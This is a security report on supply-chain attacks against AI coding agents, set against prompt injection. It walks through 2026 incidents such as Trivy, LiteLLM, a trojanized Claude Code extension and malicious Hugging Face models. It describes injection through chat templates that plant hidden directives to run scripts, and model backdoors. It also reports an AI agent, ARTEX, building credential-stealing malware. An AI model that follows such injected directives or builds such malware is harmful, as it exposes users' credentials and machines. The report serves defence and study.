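# Supply-chain attacks on AI agents: poisoned models, packages and tools compared with attacks on the agent's reasoning

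## What an AI agent downloads, and what it trusts

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker poisons software at its source or on its way to the user, and the victims install it themselves because they trust it. Programmers have worried about this for about fifty years. AI agents make the worry more pressing because they routinely download and run other people's work, often without anyone checking each step.

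An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, run commands and call services. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds the conditions that the agent keeps its state over many turns and plans its actions toward a goal. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, credentials and permissions. In Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

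In this report, a component is anything made elsewhere that an agent loads or runs. The most familiar kind is the package, a unit of reusable code. Programmers get packages from a registry, a public service that distributes them, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Agents also load several newer kinds of component, which the example below illustrates by following an agent through a small job.

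### Adding PDF export to an application

Suppose a developer has copied an open-source invoicing application to a laptop and asks a coding agent, Claude Code, to add a button that exports an invoice as a PDF. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the developer could run in the terminal. So unless someone has set up a sandbox (a boundary that the operating system enforces around commands), any program started during the job runs with the developer's permissions.

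Before the model does any work, the harness loads the project's instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which contains conventions and standing orders for agents. The file was written by the project's maintainers or by an outsider whose change they accepted, and it comes with the repository without anyone choosing it for the task. Nothing in it executes, but its text enters the conversation at the start of every session, before the model can inspect it and decide whether to admit it. Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the folder and holds back some of the repository's content until they say yes. The guidance for the Agent Skills standard recommends a similar check, because a freshly cloned project could otherwise add instructions to the agent's context unnoticed.

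Next the agent needs a PDF library. If the project already lists one, the maintainers made the choice. If not, the model picks a name from its training or from a web page it has just read. Claude Code's rules for unattended work, which the developer Simon Willison has reprinted, treat these cases differently. They let the agent install packages that the project already declares, provided it has not edited the list in the same session. They do not extend that permission to names the agent chose itself, and the stated reason is the risk of supply-chain attacks and typosquats, which are malicious packages with names almost identical to popular ones.

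Most of the code from unknown authors arrives in the next step, installation. The installer also fetches the library's dependencies, the packages it needs in order to work, along with their own dependencies. Neither the developer nor the model chose these packages or, most likely, has heard of their authors. Any of them may contain an install script, code that runs during installation, before anyone has used the library. The model could read the files afterwards, but the script would already have run.

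Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, the harness asks the developer for approval before running most shell commands. In auto mode, the starting mode in the terminal for recent versions, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. In both modes, the developer or the model reviews an action, here a one-line install command, and approving it also approves whatever the fetched code then does.

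The agent now looks for advice on laying out a PDF and finds a skill that the developer installed earlier. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. Its main file, SKILL.md, has a short description that the model sees from the start of the session, and the full text loads only when the skill is used. A third party wrote this skill, the developer chose to install it, and the model chose to apply it. The model reads the instructions but doesn't have to read the scripts. For example, Claude can run the Python script bundled with Anthropic's own PDF skill without loading it into context, which Anthropic presents as an advantage. This saves time and money, but it also means the model can run a program without having seen its code.

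To check the result, the agent calls a tool server that turns PDF pages into images. A tool server is a program that offers an agent extra tools, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The developer added this one to the configuration months ago. The harness starts a local server as an ordinary process on the machine, so the server's code is running before the model calls any tool. The model reads the server's description of its tools and, later, their results, both of which are text from someone the developer doesn't know.

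Finally, the developer wants the exported files to work with screen readers, so the agent downloads a small model that recognises headings and tables on a page. Most of the download is weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Neither the agent nor the developer can learn much by reading them. Some model formats can also contain program code that runs as the file loads.

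### Persuasion and component compromise

An attacker who wants this laptop therefore has two routes to it.

One way to attack an agent is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts text where the agent will read it, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text could be in the instruction file, a library's documentation, a tool's description or a web page. The attack works only if the model follows the text, so the model's judgement can block it, though that judgement may be unreliable.

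The other route is to compromise a component that runs, or that shapes the agent, regardless of what the model concludes. The install script is the plainest case. The model may be excellent at spotting suspicious instructions, and it makes no difference, because nothing asked for its opinion. A hook, which is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point such as the start of a session, belongs here too. So does a hidden flaw in the weights of the agent's own model, for a slightly different reason: there the faculty that would have done the judging is itself the compromised part. (The little heading-recogniser in the PDF job does not steer the agent. A flaw in its weights could spoil the application's output. Code in its file could take the laptop.)

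Skills do not fit neatly under either supply-chain attacks or attacks on the agent's reasoning. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a malicious skill in an open marketplace. It attributes the vulnerability to the agent's habit of following instructions, which makes the attack a form of persuasion, but it also counts the skill's bundled code among the dangers. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that skills, unlike tools that return a result and stop, can change which tools the agent may use and how it understands the task. *SkillGate* (2026) says that a skill affects the agent as soon as it enters the context, whereas a code dependency executes only when something calls it. This understates the risk of dependencies, since an install script runs without waiting for a call. But the paper is right that scanners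 built to examine code find little to analyze in a page of plain English.

The division matters in practice because defences tend to cover only one side. Chu divides the agent and its surroundings into seven layers, with the underlying model at the bottom, the ecosystem of third-party components sixth and governance at the top, and argues for a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Real attacks often span more than one layer. Still, a filter that examines the text entering the model's context will not detect a malicious install script, and a malware scanner will not detect text written to manipulate the agent.

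### Five compromises that look alike from outside

When something goes wrong, the evidence may not show which route the attacker took. Suppose the log shows that the agent read a file of cloud passwords and sent its contents to an unknown address. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguishes several mechanisms that people often confuse, and notes that they can all leave the same record of tool calls or cause the same loss of data. One of them is a hosted service that keeps what its users send, which requires no attack on the agent. The mechanisms differ in where the malicious part is, and therefore in what removes it.

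| Mechanism | Where the malicious part sits | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned backdoor | The model's weights, or an add-on that modifies them | Replacing the model with a known-good copy |
| Poisoned memory | Stored notes, records or documents that the harness brings back in later sessions | Rebuilding the store from entries of known origin |
| Poisoned harness file | A startup instruction, skill, plugin, tool description or hook | Restoring signed configuration; for skills, plugins and hooks, the same clean-up as for malware |
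| Passing prompt injection | An email, web page or tool result in the current session | Clearing the context and quarantining the text |
| Plain malware | Code in a package, a script or a model's loading code | Uninstalling it, rebuilding the software environment and changing every credential within reach |

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Matsuoka reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for the top row, but shows that memory and harness files can produce the same pattern. With *a* for the agent's action, the pattern is

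$$P_{\theta}(a \mid s)=T(s)\,M(a \mid s)+\bigl(1-T(s)\bigr)\,B(a \mid s),\qquad s=(x,e,m,h)$$

Here θ stands for the agent's weights and *s* for everything else it works from, which includes the current conversation *x*, surroundings *e* such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents, the memory *m* and the state of the harness *h*. The agent follows the malicious policy *M* when the trigger *T* is 1, and the normal policy *B* when it is 0. A learned backdoor stores this rule mainly in θ, but an attacker who cannot change the weights can get the same switch by writing to *m*, *e* or *h*. The action *a* is the same in each case, so watching only the actions does not reveal where the rule is stored. Finding no backdoor in θ also does not show that *m*, *e* and *h* are safe.

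An attack can move from one category to another while it is under way. A malicious paragraph on a web page is a temporary injection if the model follows it once and the session ends, but it becomes a lasting implant if the agent saves it to memory and the harness reloads it in a later session. Matsuoka counts an implant as durable if it survives clearing the current context.

Plain malware does not need the model at all. Matsuoka lists five conditions for a learned malicious policy to steal data: the agent can reach a secret, the trigger fires, the agent has authority to act, a path out of the machine is open, and someone can receive the result. Removing any one of them stops the theft. A malicious install script needs no trigger and has the developer's authority from its first instruction, so it needs only a secret it can reach, a path out and a recipient. One such campaign in May 2026,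 which Matsuoka discusses, compromised about 323 npm packages.

### Why reading the source code is not enough

An agent could read everything before it runs anything, since models read code quickly and do not get bored. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the printed version of a Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, makes an old argument about the limits of this approach.

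Thompson's target was the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this alteration, so he added another, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it translated itself. He then compiled the altered version once, installed the binary, and deleted both alterations from the source. After that, the compiler's clean source still produced a poisoned compiler, which added the secret password to the login program even though that program's source was clean too. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," he concluded, and no amount of scrutinising source code would change that.

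Thompson had built the attack he described in "Reflections on Trusting Trust". *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) reproduces it from his files, which date from June 1975 and contain 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. One group of Unix users copied the compromised compiler and noticed something wrong only because a bug made it grow each time it compiled itself.

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a way to detect the kind of backdoor Thompson described without relying on reading code. The suspect compiler's source is built with a second, independent compiler, and the resulting compiler builds the same source again. If the final output matches bit for bit what the suspect compiler produces from its own source, then either both compilers are clean or both carry the same backdoor, which is unlikely if they have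 separate origins. The method needs an independent compiler and a build process that gives identical output every time. There may be no comparable check for a model's weights, as Matsuoka notes, because often no known-clean copy exists to compare against and nobody has a dependable way to identify a behaviour by inspecting the weights.

In the PDF job, an agent that studies the library's public source code has not examined the package that the registry serves, which may differ, or the installer and other tools that handle it on the laptop. Thompson's attack shows a limit on what inspection can prove, but attackers rarely need to exploit that limit. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* notes that almost nobody checks the code they download from strangers, so far easier attacks are available.

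### Which route pays better

Both routes to the laptop are open during the same afternoon's work. The rest of the discussion is about which one gives an attacker more for the same effort, and when.

An attack can achieve more by reaching more machines, gaining more power over each one, or lasting longer. The effort includes writing the attack, getting it in front of the agent, and avoiding detection. A malicious paragraph takes almost no effort to write, but it has to manipulate the model each time, and its effect normally ends with the session. A poisoned package may require a stolen publishing account or a well-chosen name, but it then runs on every machine that installs it. According to Matsuoka, code hidden in a model file is easier to make reliable than a learned backdoor, but also easier for ordinary security tools to find.

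The same attack can have different effects depending on the agent's harness. If an agent installs packages in a disposable sandbox with no credentials and no outbound network access, a poisoned install script has very little to steal. An agent with a mailbox and a browser instead of a terminal may install no packages, which would leave an attacker only text to poison.

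## The case for attacking packages and tools instead of the agent's reasoning

For a coding agent with a terminal and a developer's permissions, there is a strong case that an attacker gains more for the effort by poisoning a component than by attacking the agent's reasoning. The software consultancy Thoughtworks makes this case on commercial grounds. A developer's workstation holds source code, logged-in sessions, cloud credentials and connections to the systems that build and deploy software. An attacker who compromises one popular tool gets access to many such machines at once, and can profit through extortion, stolen code or crypto mining.

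Spelled out for agents, the argument has four premises:

1. Installed code runs without passing through the model, like the install script in the PDF job. Eric Paulsen of the development-tools company Coder, quoted in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), calls installing a package "an act of trust".
2. One poisoned release reaches everyone who updates. The attacker does the work once and the registry delivers it.
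3. The code inherits the agent's credentials, since both run under the developer's account.
4. Making the model more resistant to manipulation does not lower the success rate.

If all four claims hold, an attacker who wants the contents of the agent's machine gets more for the effort by poisoning a component than by writing text to sway the model. The claim about resistance follows almost directly from the claim that the code bypasses the model. The claims about reach and credentials are empirical and can be tested against three well-documented attacks from 2026.

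### How a trusted package turns hostile

Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, so attackers have to lure people in with a lookalike name or a shared link. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns malware that attackers insert into packages already in wide use.

To do that, the attacker needs the right to publish. Maintainers often upload releases with an API token, a string that works like a password and stays valid until someone revokes it. An attacker can steal a token from a developer's infected machine, or from the server that automatically tests, packages and publishes a project's code if the automation has a weakness. With the token, the attacker can upload a release under the package's real name and the next version number without changing the project's public source code. When attackers published three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package in May 2026, StepSecurity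 found no matching release or build for any of them in Microsoft's repository.

After publishing a malicious version, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more to deliver it. Unless the user has specified an exact version, the installer fetches the newest one that fits the request, and many editors update their extensions automatically.

The code then has to run, and an install script can run it. Desimone (2026), in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, describes how attackers hijacked a maintainer's account for Axios, one of the most popular packages on npm. They left Axios's own code alone and added a dependency whose install script deployed the malware. In Python, code can also be loaded by a line in a .pth file, a small file in the packages folder that Python processes each time it starts. The .pth file in one malicious release of Microsoft's agent-framework was 23 bytes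 long, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*. So a developer can install a package, never use it, and still run the malware the next time any Python program starts in that environment.

Attackers usually leave the genuine functions working, so nothing looks broken. They often steal other people's publishing tokens, which let them start again with another package. PyPI expects this cycle to continue as long as it yields credentials.

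### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source security scanner that many projects run automatically on their build servers. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, describes how attackers compromised the scanner. In late February 2026, they exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. On 19 March the attackers used them to publish a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4, and to tamper with the ready-made Trivy step that other projects include in their GitHub workflows.

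Projects usually refer to a version of that step by a tag, a label that anyone who controls the repository can move. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code. Even a project that had deliberately stayed on a version from 2021 got the new code, with no change in its own files.

The malicious release was available for about three hours and twenty minutes, and the altered workflow step for about twelve hours. The malware ran before the real scan, so the jobs finished as usual. The malware looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which grant remote login), database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On the machines GitHub provides for such jobs, it searched the memory of the process that held the job's secrets.

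There is no firm count of victims. *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* reports more than 10,000 workflow files that refer to the affected steps, and Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* cites an estimate of at least 1,000 corporate cloud environments. A reference in a workflow file shows that a project was exposed but doesn't establish that it lost anything.

LiteLLM, a gateway through which applications reach language models from many companies, was certainly one of the victims. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the compromise to the Trivy scan in its own build process. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. Version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later, according to Integrity360. The security company Corgea reports that 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the affected part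 of LiteLLM, while 1.82.8 ran every time Python started. Both versions searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables (settings that often hold keys), then encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM says the malware was available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when the registry stops offering a release. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when LiteLLM's 40 minutes would already have ended. Integrity360's timeline also fits PyPI's figure. According to Integrity360, FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware, discovered it at 11:48 because a bug made it multiply until it crashed a machine. Without that bug, the malware might have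 stayed available longer.

In that window the two versions had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's normal traffic of roughly 1,700 installs a minute and estimated that 40 to 50 percent of all installs take the newest version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because that image pins its package versions. The 119,000 includes repeat downloads, though, since a build server that reinstalls everything for each job adds to the count every time.

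That week, the same group compromised another PyPI package, telnyx, for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Desimone blames the successive compromises of Trivy, LiteLLM and telnyx on stolen credentials that nobody replaced quickly enough.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

The October case began several steps away from the developers it reached. Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies, including Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, a security failure at a cloud provider on 23 October let intruders into Fireworks's development systems the next day. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks.

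Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what happened next, based on Cursor's own disclosure. The key gave the attacker access to a read-only store that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. The store held traces of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, and some of the traces contained credentials in plain text. The attacker used those credentials to get into online tools that Cursor's staff used, and eventually obtained an internal credential that could publish to Cursor's extension marketplace.

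On 29 October the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace's cache, where they looked like a legitimate update. They stayed there for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and reached at most 5,000 users by Cursor's count. Researchers at the security firm Phorion explain the mechanism in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The extra code was placed ahead of the genuine extension and ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before normal start-up and without a click. It added the attacker's SSH key to the machine, opened a tunnel to the attacker's server and set itself to restart after a reboot.

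The code sent the attacker only the machine's name, the user's name and email address, and the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets, but not their values. The tunnel was supposed to let the attacker log in later and take the rest. But turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which Cursor says the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows machines, so the attacker could not have logged in to those. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported no further malware on the affected machines.

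Accounts differ on where the bad copies came from. Phorion said it had found one on Open VSX, the open marketplace that editors such as Cursor rely on. According to the summary in TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor later reported that the fault lay in its own marketplace, not in Open VSX or Anthropic's own extension. Cursor's account is probably right, since it admits a fault of Cursor's own.

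### Two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft's agent-framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November 2026, at 20:35 UTC, an attacker published version 1.26.1 on PyPI from the project's own account. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker published 1.26.2 from the same account, and PyPI removed it in about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

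Both releases ran every time Python started. They copied environment variables, including those of up to 300 other running programs, and the credential files of Azure, npm, Git, Docker and other services. They also requested new access tokens from the cloud services the machine could reach. Changing every stored password during the clean-up would not cancel a token obtained this way. StepSecurity, one of the firms that caught the releases, cautions that nobody has confirmed a successful request.

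TechRadar estimates that the malicious versions were downloaded about 150 times, based on an average of 6,900 downloads a day for the package. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly 190,000 monthly downloads that news reports led with. Even this estimate is a guess, because the public statistics cover the whole project and do not separate out the two malicious releases. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that researchers suspected someone had taken over a publishing account, and that Microsoft said it had made some repositories private while it investigated. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that at the end of November Microsoft still could not say when the source repository would reopen.

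### How well the premises hold up

The claim that installed code bypasses the model holds in all three incidents, since the Trivy step, the start-up files and the altered extension all ran without any model reviewing them. An agent's reasoning may still matter earlier, when it decides whether to install something. In these cases the agent would have had little reason for suspicion, because the names and publishing channels were genuine and the version numbers looked ordinary. The claim is safest if it covers only what happens after the decision to install.

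An attack's reach is less dependable than the argument suggests. The malicious LiteLLM releases drew about 800 times as many downloads as the estimate for agent-framework, partly because LiteLLM is far more popular and partly because PyPI took five times as long to stop the first malicious release. A malicious update reaches only the people who install it before somebody notices, although the moved Trivy tags also affected users who had chosen not to update. A release can also go on doing harm after its removal. The Trivy compromise led to the malicious LiteLLM releases, whose 119,000 downloads would not appear in any count of Trivy users.

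The premise about credentials is imprecise, because malicious code gets the permissions of the account it runs under, which may be wider or narrower than the agent's. The agent-framework malware read the settings of unrelated programs, so a harness that hid a key from the model would not necessarily have hidden it from the malware. The Claude Code extension, by contrast, failed on many machines because it lacked administrator rights.

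The value of such credentials is clearer. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites the security company Wiz, which counted at least 14 AI developer platforms that reported incidents in October and early November 2026. Wiz traced two stolen keys for language models. Someone had tested both within 30 minutes, and one was later used to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours at its owner's expense. Wiz estimated that the two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices. The thieves took these keys from the platforms' own systems, not through a poisoned package, but credential-stealing malware on a developer's machine collects the same kind of key.

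The most useful evidence for the claim about the model's resistance is the August 2025 compromise of Nx, a popular build tool on npm, because that attack did involve models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* describes how the malicious releases looked for command-line agents on the victim's machine, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted them to search for secrets. About 75 percent of these attempts failed, according to Wiz's analysis as reported in Greenbot's *AI turned against developers* (2025). Some failed because the tool was missing or badly configured and others because the model refused, but the figure does not separate these causes. Still, the attackers gave the models a chance to refuse by enlisting them, whereas ordinary credential stealers, such as those in Trivy, LiteLLM and agent-framework, do not.

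Better models can help defend against poisoned packages. Desimone's monitoring tool compares each new release of a popular package with the previous one and asks a language model whether the change is malicious, which is how he caught the Axios compromise. Here the model works as a scanner, before anyone installs the release. The premise is true of an agent's resistance to hostile text, but a model that reads code well could still shorten the time that a malicious release stays available.

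### The machine or the agent

The payloads in the three incidents stole credentials or tried to open a remote login, and none steered an agent. Malicious code in LiteLLM could in principle have rewritten prompts and replies, since they pass through the gateway, but LiteLLM reports a credential stealer and no such rewriting.

An attacker who controls the machine can also take control of the agent, since code running under the developer's account can usually edit the instruction files, stored memory and hooks that the harness will load next time. Some attackers have started doing this. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* covers a September 2026 report by Google's threat intelligence group on Dustmaker, a credential stealer that plants or alters files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. In June, an attacker used the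 same contributor account as in the durabletask compromise to put configuration files into a Microsoft repository. These files ran code when a developer opened the folder in an AI coding tool. StepSecurity considers the shift from running code at installation to running it when a folder is opened significant, because defences have concentrated on packages.

So the argument is strongest for theft. If the attacker instead wants the agent to approve a false invoice, or to write a subtle flaw into a product over several weeks, a malicious release that gives access to the machine helps, but the attacker must still alter the agent's instructions without anyone noticing or do the work directly.

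The victims varied. The Trivy attack mainly hit build servers, along with some developers' machines. In *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, Aikido likewise expects the worst damage on build servers that did a fresh install in those 45 minutes. The extension reached developers' own machines, and anyone with automatic updates on could receive it without doing anything. The victims closest to agents appear in LiteLLM's notice, which warns people who didn't choose to install LiteLLM but received it as a dependency of an agent framework or a tool server.

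### The objection that nothing here is specific to AI

Every technique in these incidents also works against a company that has never used an agent. Thoughtworks says the strategy predates AI and points to the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which one trusted update gave attackers a route to thousands of customers. Trivy and Axios are a conventional security tool and a conventional package. On this view, the reasons for attacking an agent's components are the same as those for attacking anyone's components, and the involvement of agents is incidental.

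Supporters of the argument can accept all of these points about technique. They reply that the old attack now gains attackers more than it used to, because agents install software with nobody watching and hold an unusual number of credentials.

The part about unattended installation is plausible but thinly supported. Google's researchers judge that AI assistants have sped up development and that people have "likely" reduced their scrutiny of third-party packages as a result. They also note that the spread of language models has brought many new open-source components, such as tool servers. These are expert judgements, not measurements, and none of the accounts of the three incidents counts how many malicious installs an agent began. Build servers have also been installing packages unattended for years, and the Trivy attack hit build servers. Coding agents bring unattended installation to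 the developer's laptop, where the developer's personal logins are.

The evidence on credentials is better. Keys for language models are a fairly new target, and Wiz describes intermediaries who resell access to them, which makes the theft profitable and attracts more thieves. Agents also leave credentials in places where nobody used to look for them. The attacker who tampered with the Claude Code extension was able to do so by reading old transcripts of agent sessions. A transcript can contain anything the user pasted in or the agent printed from a file, and it can outlast the session by months. In Cursor's case, the company had stored the transcripts where an outside supplier could read them, and a conversation from 2025 could contain a key that was still valid in October 2026.

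## Malicious code in model repositories and model files

Developers get most open models, whose weights anyone may download, from Hugging Face. Anyone can open an account and publish there, and many programs fetch models from it by name, as an installer fetches packages. The argument about poisoned packages should therefore also apply to models, provided that downloading one can lead to code running on the user's machine.

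A model's weights can't run malicious code by themselves, because the program that loads them only does arithmetic with them, although training can hide a backdoor in them. But a model also comes in a file format, often with some Python files, a template that lays out every conversation, and a page with a name and instructions. An attacker can use any of these without tampering with the weights, or without including any weights at all.

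### A file format that can call functions

Whoever trained the heading-recogniser in the PDF job had to save it to disk. For years the usual choice was pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader follows to rebuild an object. Some instructions supply data, and others call a named Python function on that data. Pickle needs these calls because some objects can't be rebuilt just by copying values, but the format doesn't limit which functions a file can call. A file can therefore run an operating-system command as the model loads, much as an install script runs during installation.

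*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), published on a personal website, describes a March 2026 case in which a repository posed as a version of the Qwen2 language model. The repository had no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. It was downloaded 108 times in three days. Each of Hugging Face's several file scanners had either returned "No issue" or still had the file in its queue.

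The scanners had missed malicious pickle files before. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face with malicious code in their pickle files. According to heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform*, two of the scanners found no problem and a third apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle. The model the researchers examined appeared to be a test of the technique.

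Hugging Face developed safetensors to replace pickle. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each block of numbers by name, type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions for the loader to carry out, so attackers can't exploit it in the way that pickle allows. 黃, citing the firm Spectrum Security in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, notes that the format also forbids extra data after the last block.

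Storing weights in the safetensors format prevents them from running code when they are loaded. But the weights file usually sits in a repository with other files, and safetensors doesn't protect against Python code in the same folder, a template stored separately, or instructions on a page to run a script. It also doesn't show who produced the weights, which requires model signing.

### Python files that come with the model

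Hugging Face's transformers library, which many programs use to load models, contains the code for common model designs. A new design needs its own code, which the model's author can put in the model's repository. A configuration file lists the Python files to use. Importing a Python file runs its code, and the library imports these files only if the user permits it with the `trust_remote_code` setting.

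The setting is off by default, but a model with an unfamiliar design won't load without it, and the resulting error message includes instructions for turning it on. For an agent trying to get the model working, turning it on is the obvious next step. If the agent does so without reading the files, it has approved a stranger's program, just as it would by approving an install command.

JFrog, a software supply-chain security company, found an attack of this kind on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises its report. A new account had published what it called a tuned version of the small Llama 3.2 model, but the repository held a credential stealer instead of model weights. The attacker had set up three ways to start the stealer: the Python files, two pickle files, and a chat template designed to escape the software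 that processes it. The stealer collected environment variables and any access token for Kubernetes, the software that manages clusters of servers. It then uploaded them as a new file to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. Servers that download models already connect to Hugging Face, so blocking unfamiliar addresses would not have stopped the upload.

The stealer first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine that had built it. JFrog concluded with high confidence from the leaked data that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. The leak included the agent's API key, database password and task list, but JFrog found no data from a real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Five hours after the first upload, the same account, under a new name, published a second malicious model, this time with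 no weights or pickle files. Hugging Face showed no warning on it, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day.

Up-to-date software would have blocked two of the three attack routes. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to build models, has by default blocked pickle files from calling arbitrary functions, and transformers processes templates in a sandbox. Neither protection helps a user who has agreed to run the repository's Python files. That code runs before the library reads any weights, so storing the weights in safetensors instead of pickle makes no difference.

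The case is also weak evidence about how much effort such an attack takes. An agent went from a first attempt to a version that triggered no warning within a day, although it exposed its own operation in the process.

### Chat templates that rewrite the conversation

A language model receives one string of text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. A small program called the chat template builds this string from the user's messages, the application's standing instructions and any tool results. It is written in Jinja, a template language with loops and conditions. People who run models on their own computers usually download them in the GGUF format, which packs the weights and the template into one file for programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama.

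Jinja can reach the Python functions underneath it, so a malicious template can run any code on the machine if a program processes it without a sandbox. JFrog showed this for early versions of llama-cpp-python, a popular loader. Later versions are safe from this attack, and so is Ollama. JFrog's November case suggests that attackers still try it, and some model servers still process templates without a sandbox.

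A template can also do harm without running code outside the template language, by changing the text the model receives. Pillar Security (2025) described templates that add a hidden instruction to the conversation when the user's message contains certain words. The user's prompt looks normal on screen and the application's instructions are unchanged, because the addition appears only in the string that reaches the model. The company also found that a repository's page on Hugging Face could display a clean template while the file contained a different one. It reported its findings to Hugging Face and LM Studio in June 2025, but neither classed them as a vulnerability in its platform, so users had to check templates themselves.

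Attackers have since used the idea. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a report for the security project Malspark, describes two campaigns. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the details.

An account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to be released soon. The other two held "uncensored" models, meaning models without the training that makes them refuse requests. Each model file had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that programs loading GGUF files do not read. The templates were clean until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with versions that made the models begin every reply with a command. Pasting the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, would extract the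 trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, logs keystrokes and can record through the webcam.

The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model that contained no trojan. Whenever a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system directive telling the agent to download a script and run it out of sight. Malspark could not recover what the script would have fetched next. 黃 writes that the user would not have to confirm anything, but that is true only if the harness lets the agent run commands without approval, an option 黃 advises turning off.

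Neither campaign is as clear an example of a component attack as a malicious pickle, because loading these files doesn't run any code. The Mir2k attack works only if a person pastes the command. The timdedid attack works only if a model obeys the directive, so it is prompt injection by an unusual route.

The timdedid attacker has an advantage over someone who plants text on a web page, because the attacker also chooses the model that will read it. A model advertised as uncensored is a sensible choice. The template also acts on every conversation, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to visit the right page. However, the timdedid models have only 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small for agent work, and probably few people had given one access to a terminal.

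### Copied names and abandoned names

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks a copy appeared on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The one difference was that it told users to download the repository and run a start-up script.

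The script printed fake training output to look like a real loader. Meanwhile, it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it, so the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository. On Windows, the malware stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, the script failed silently.

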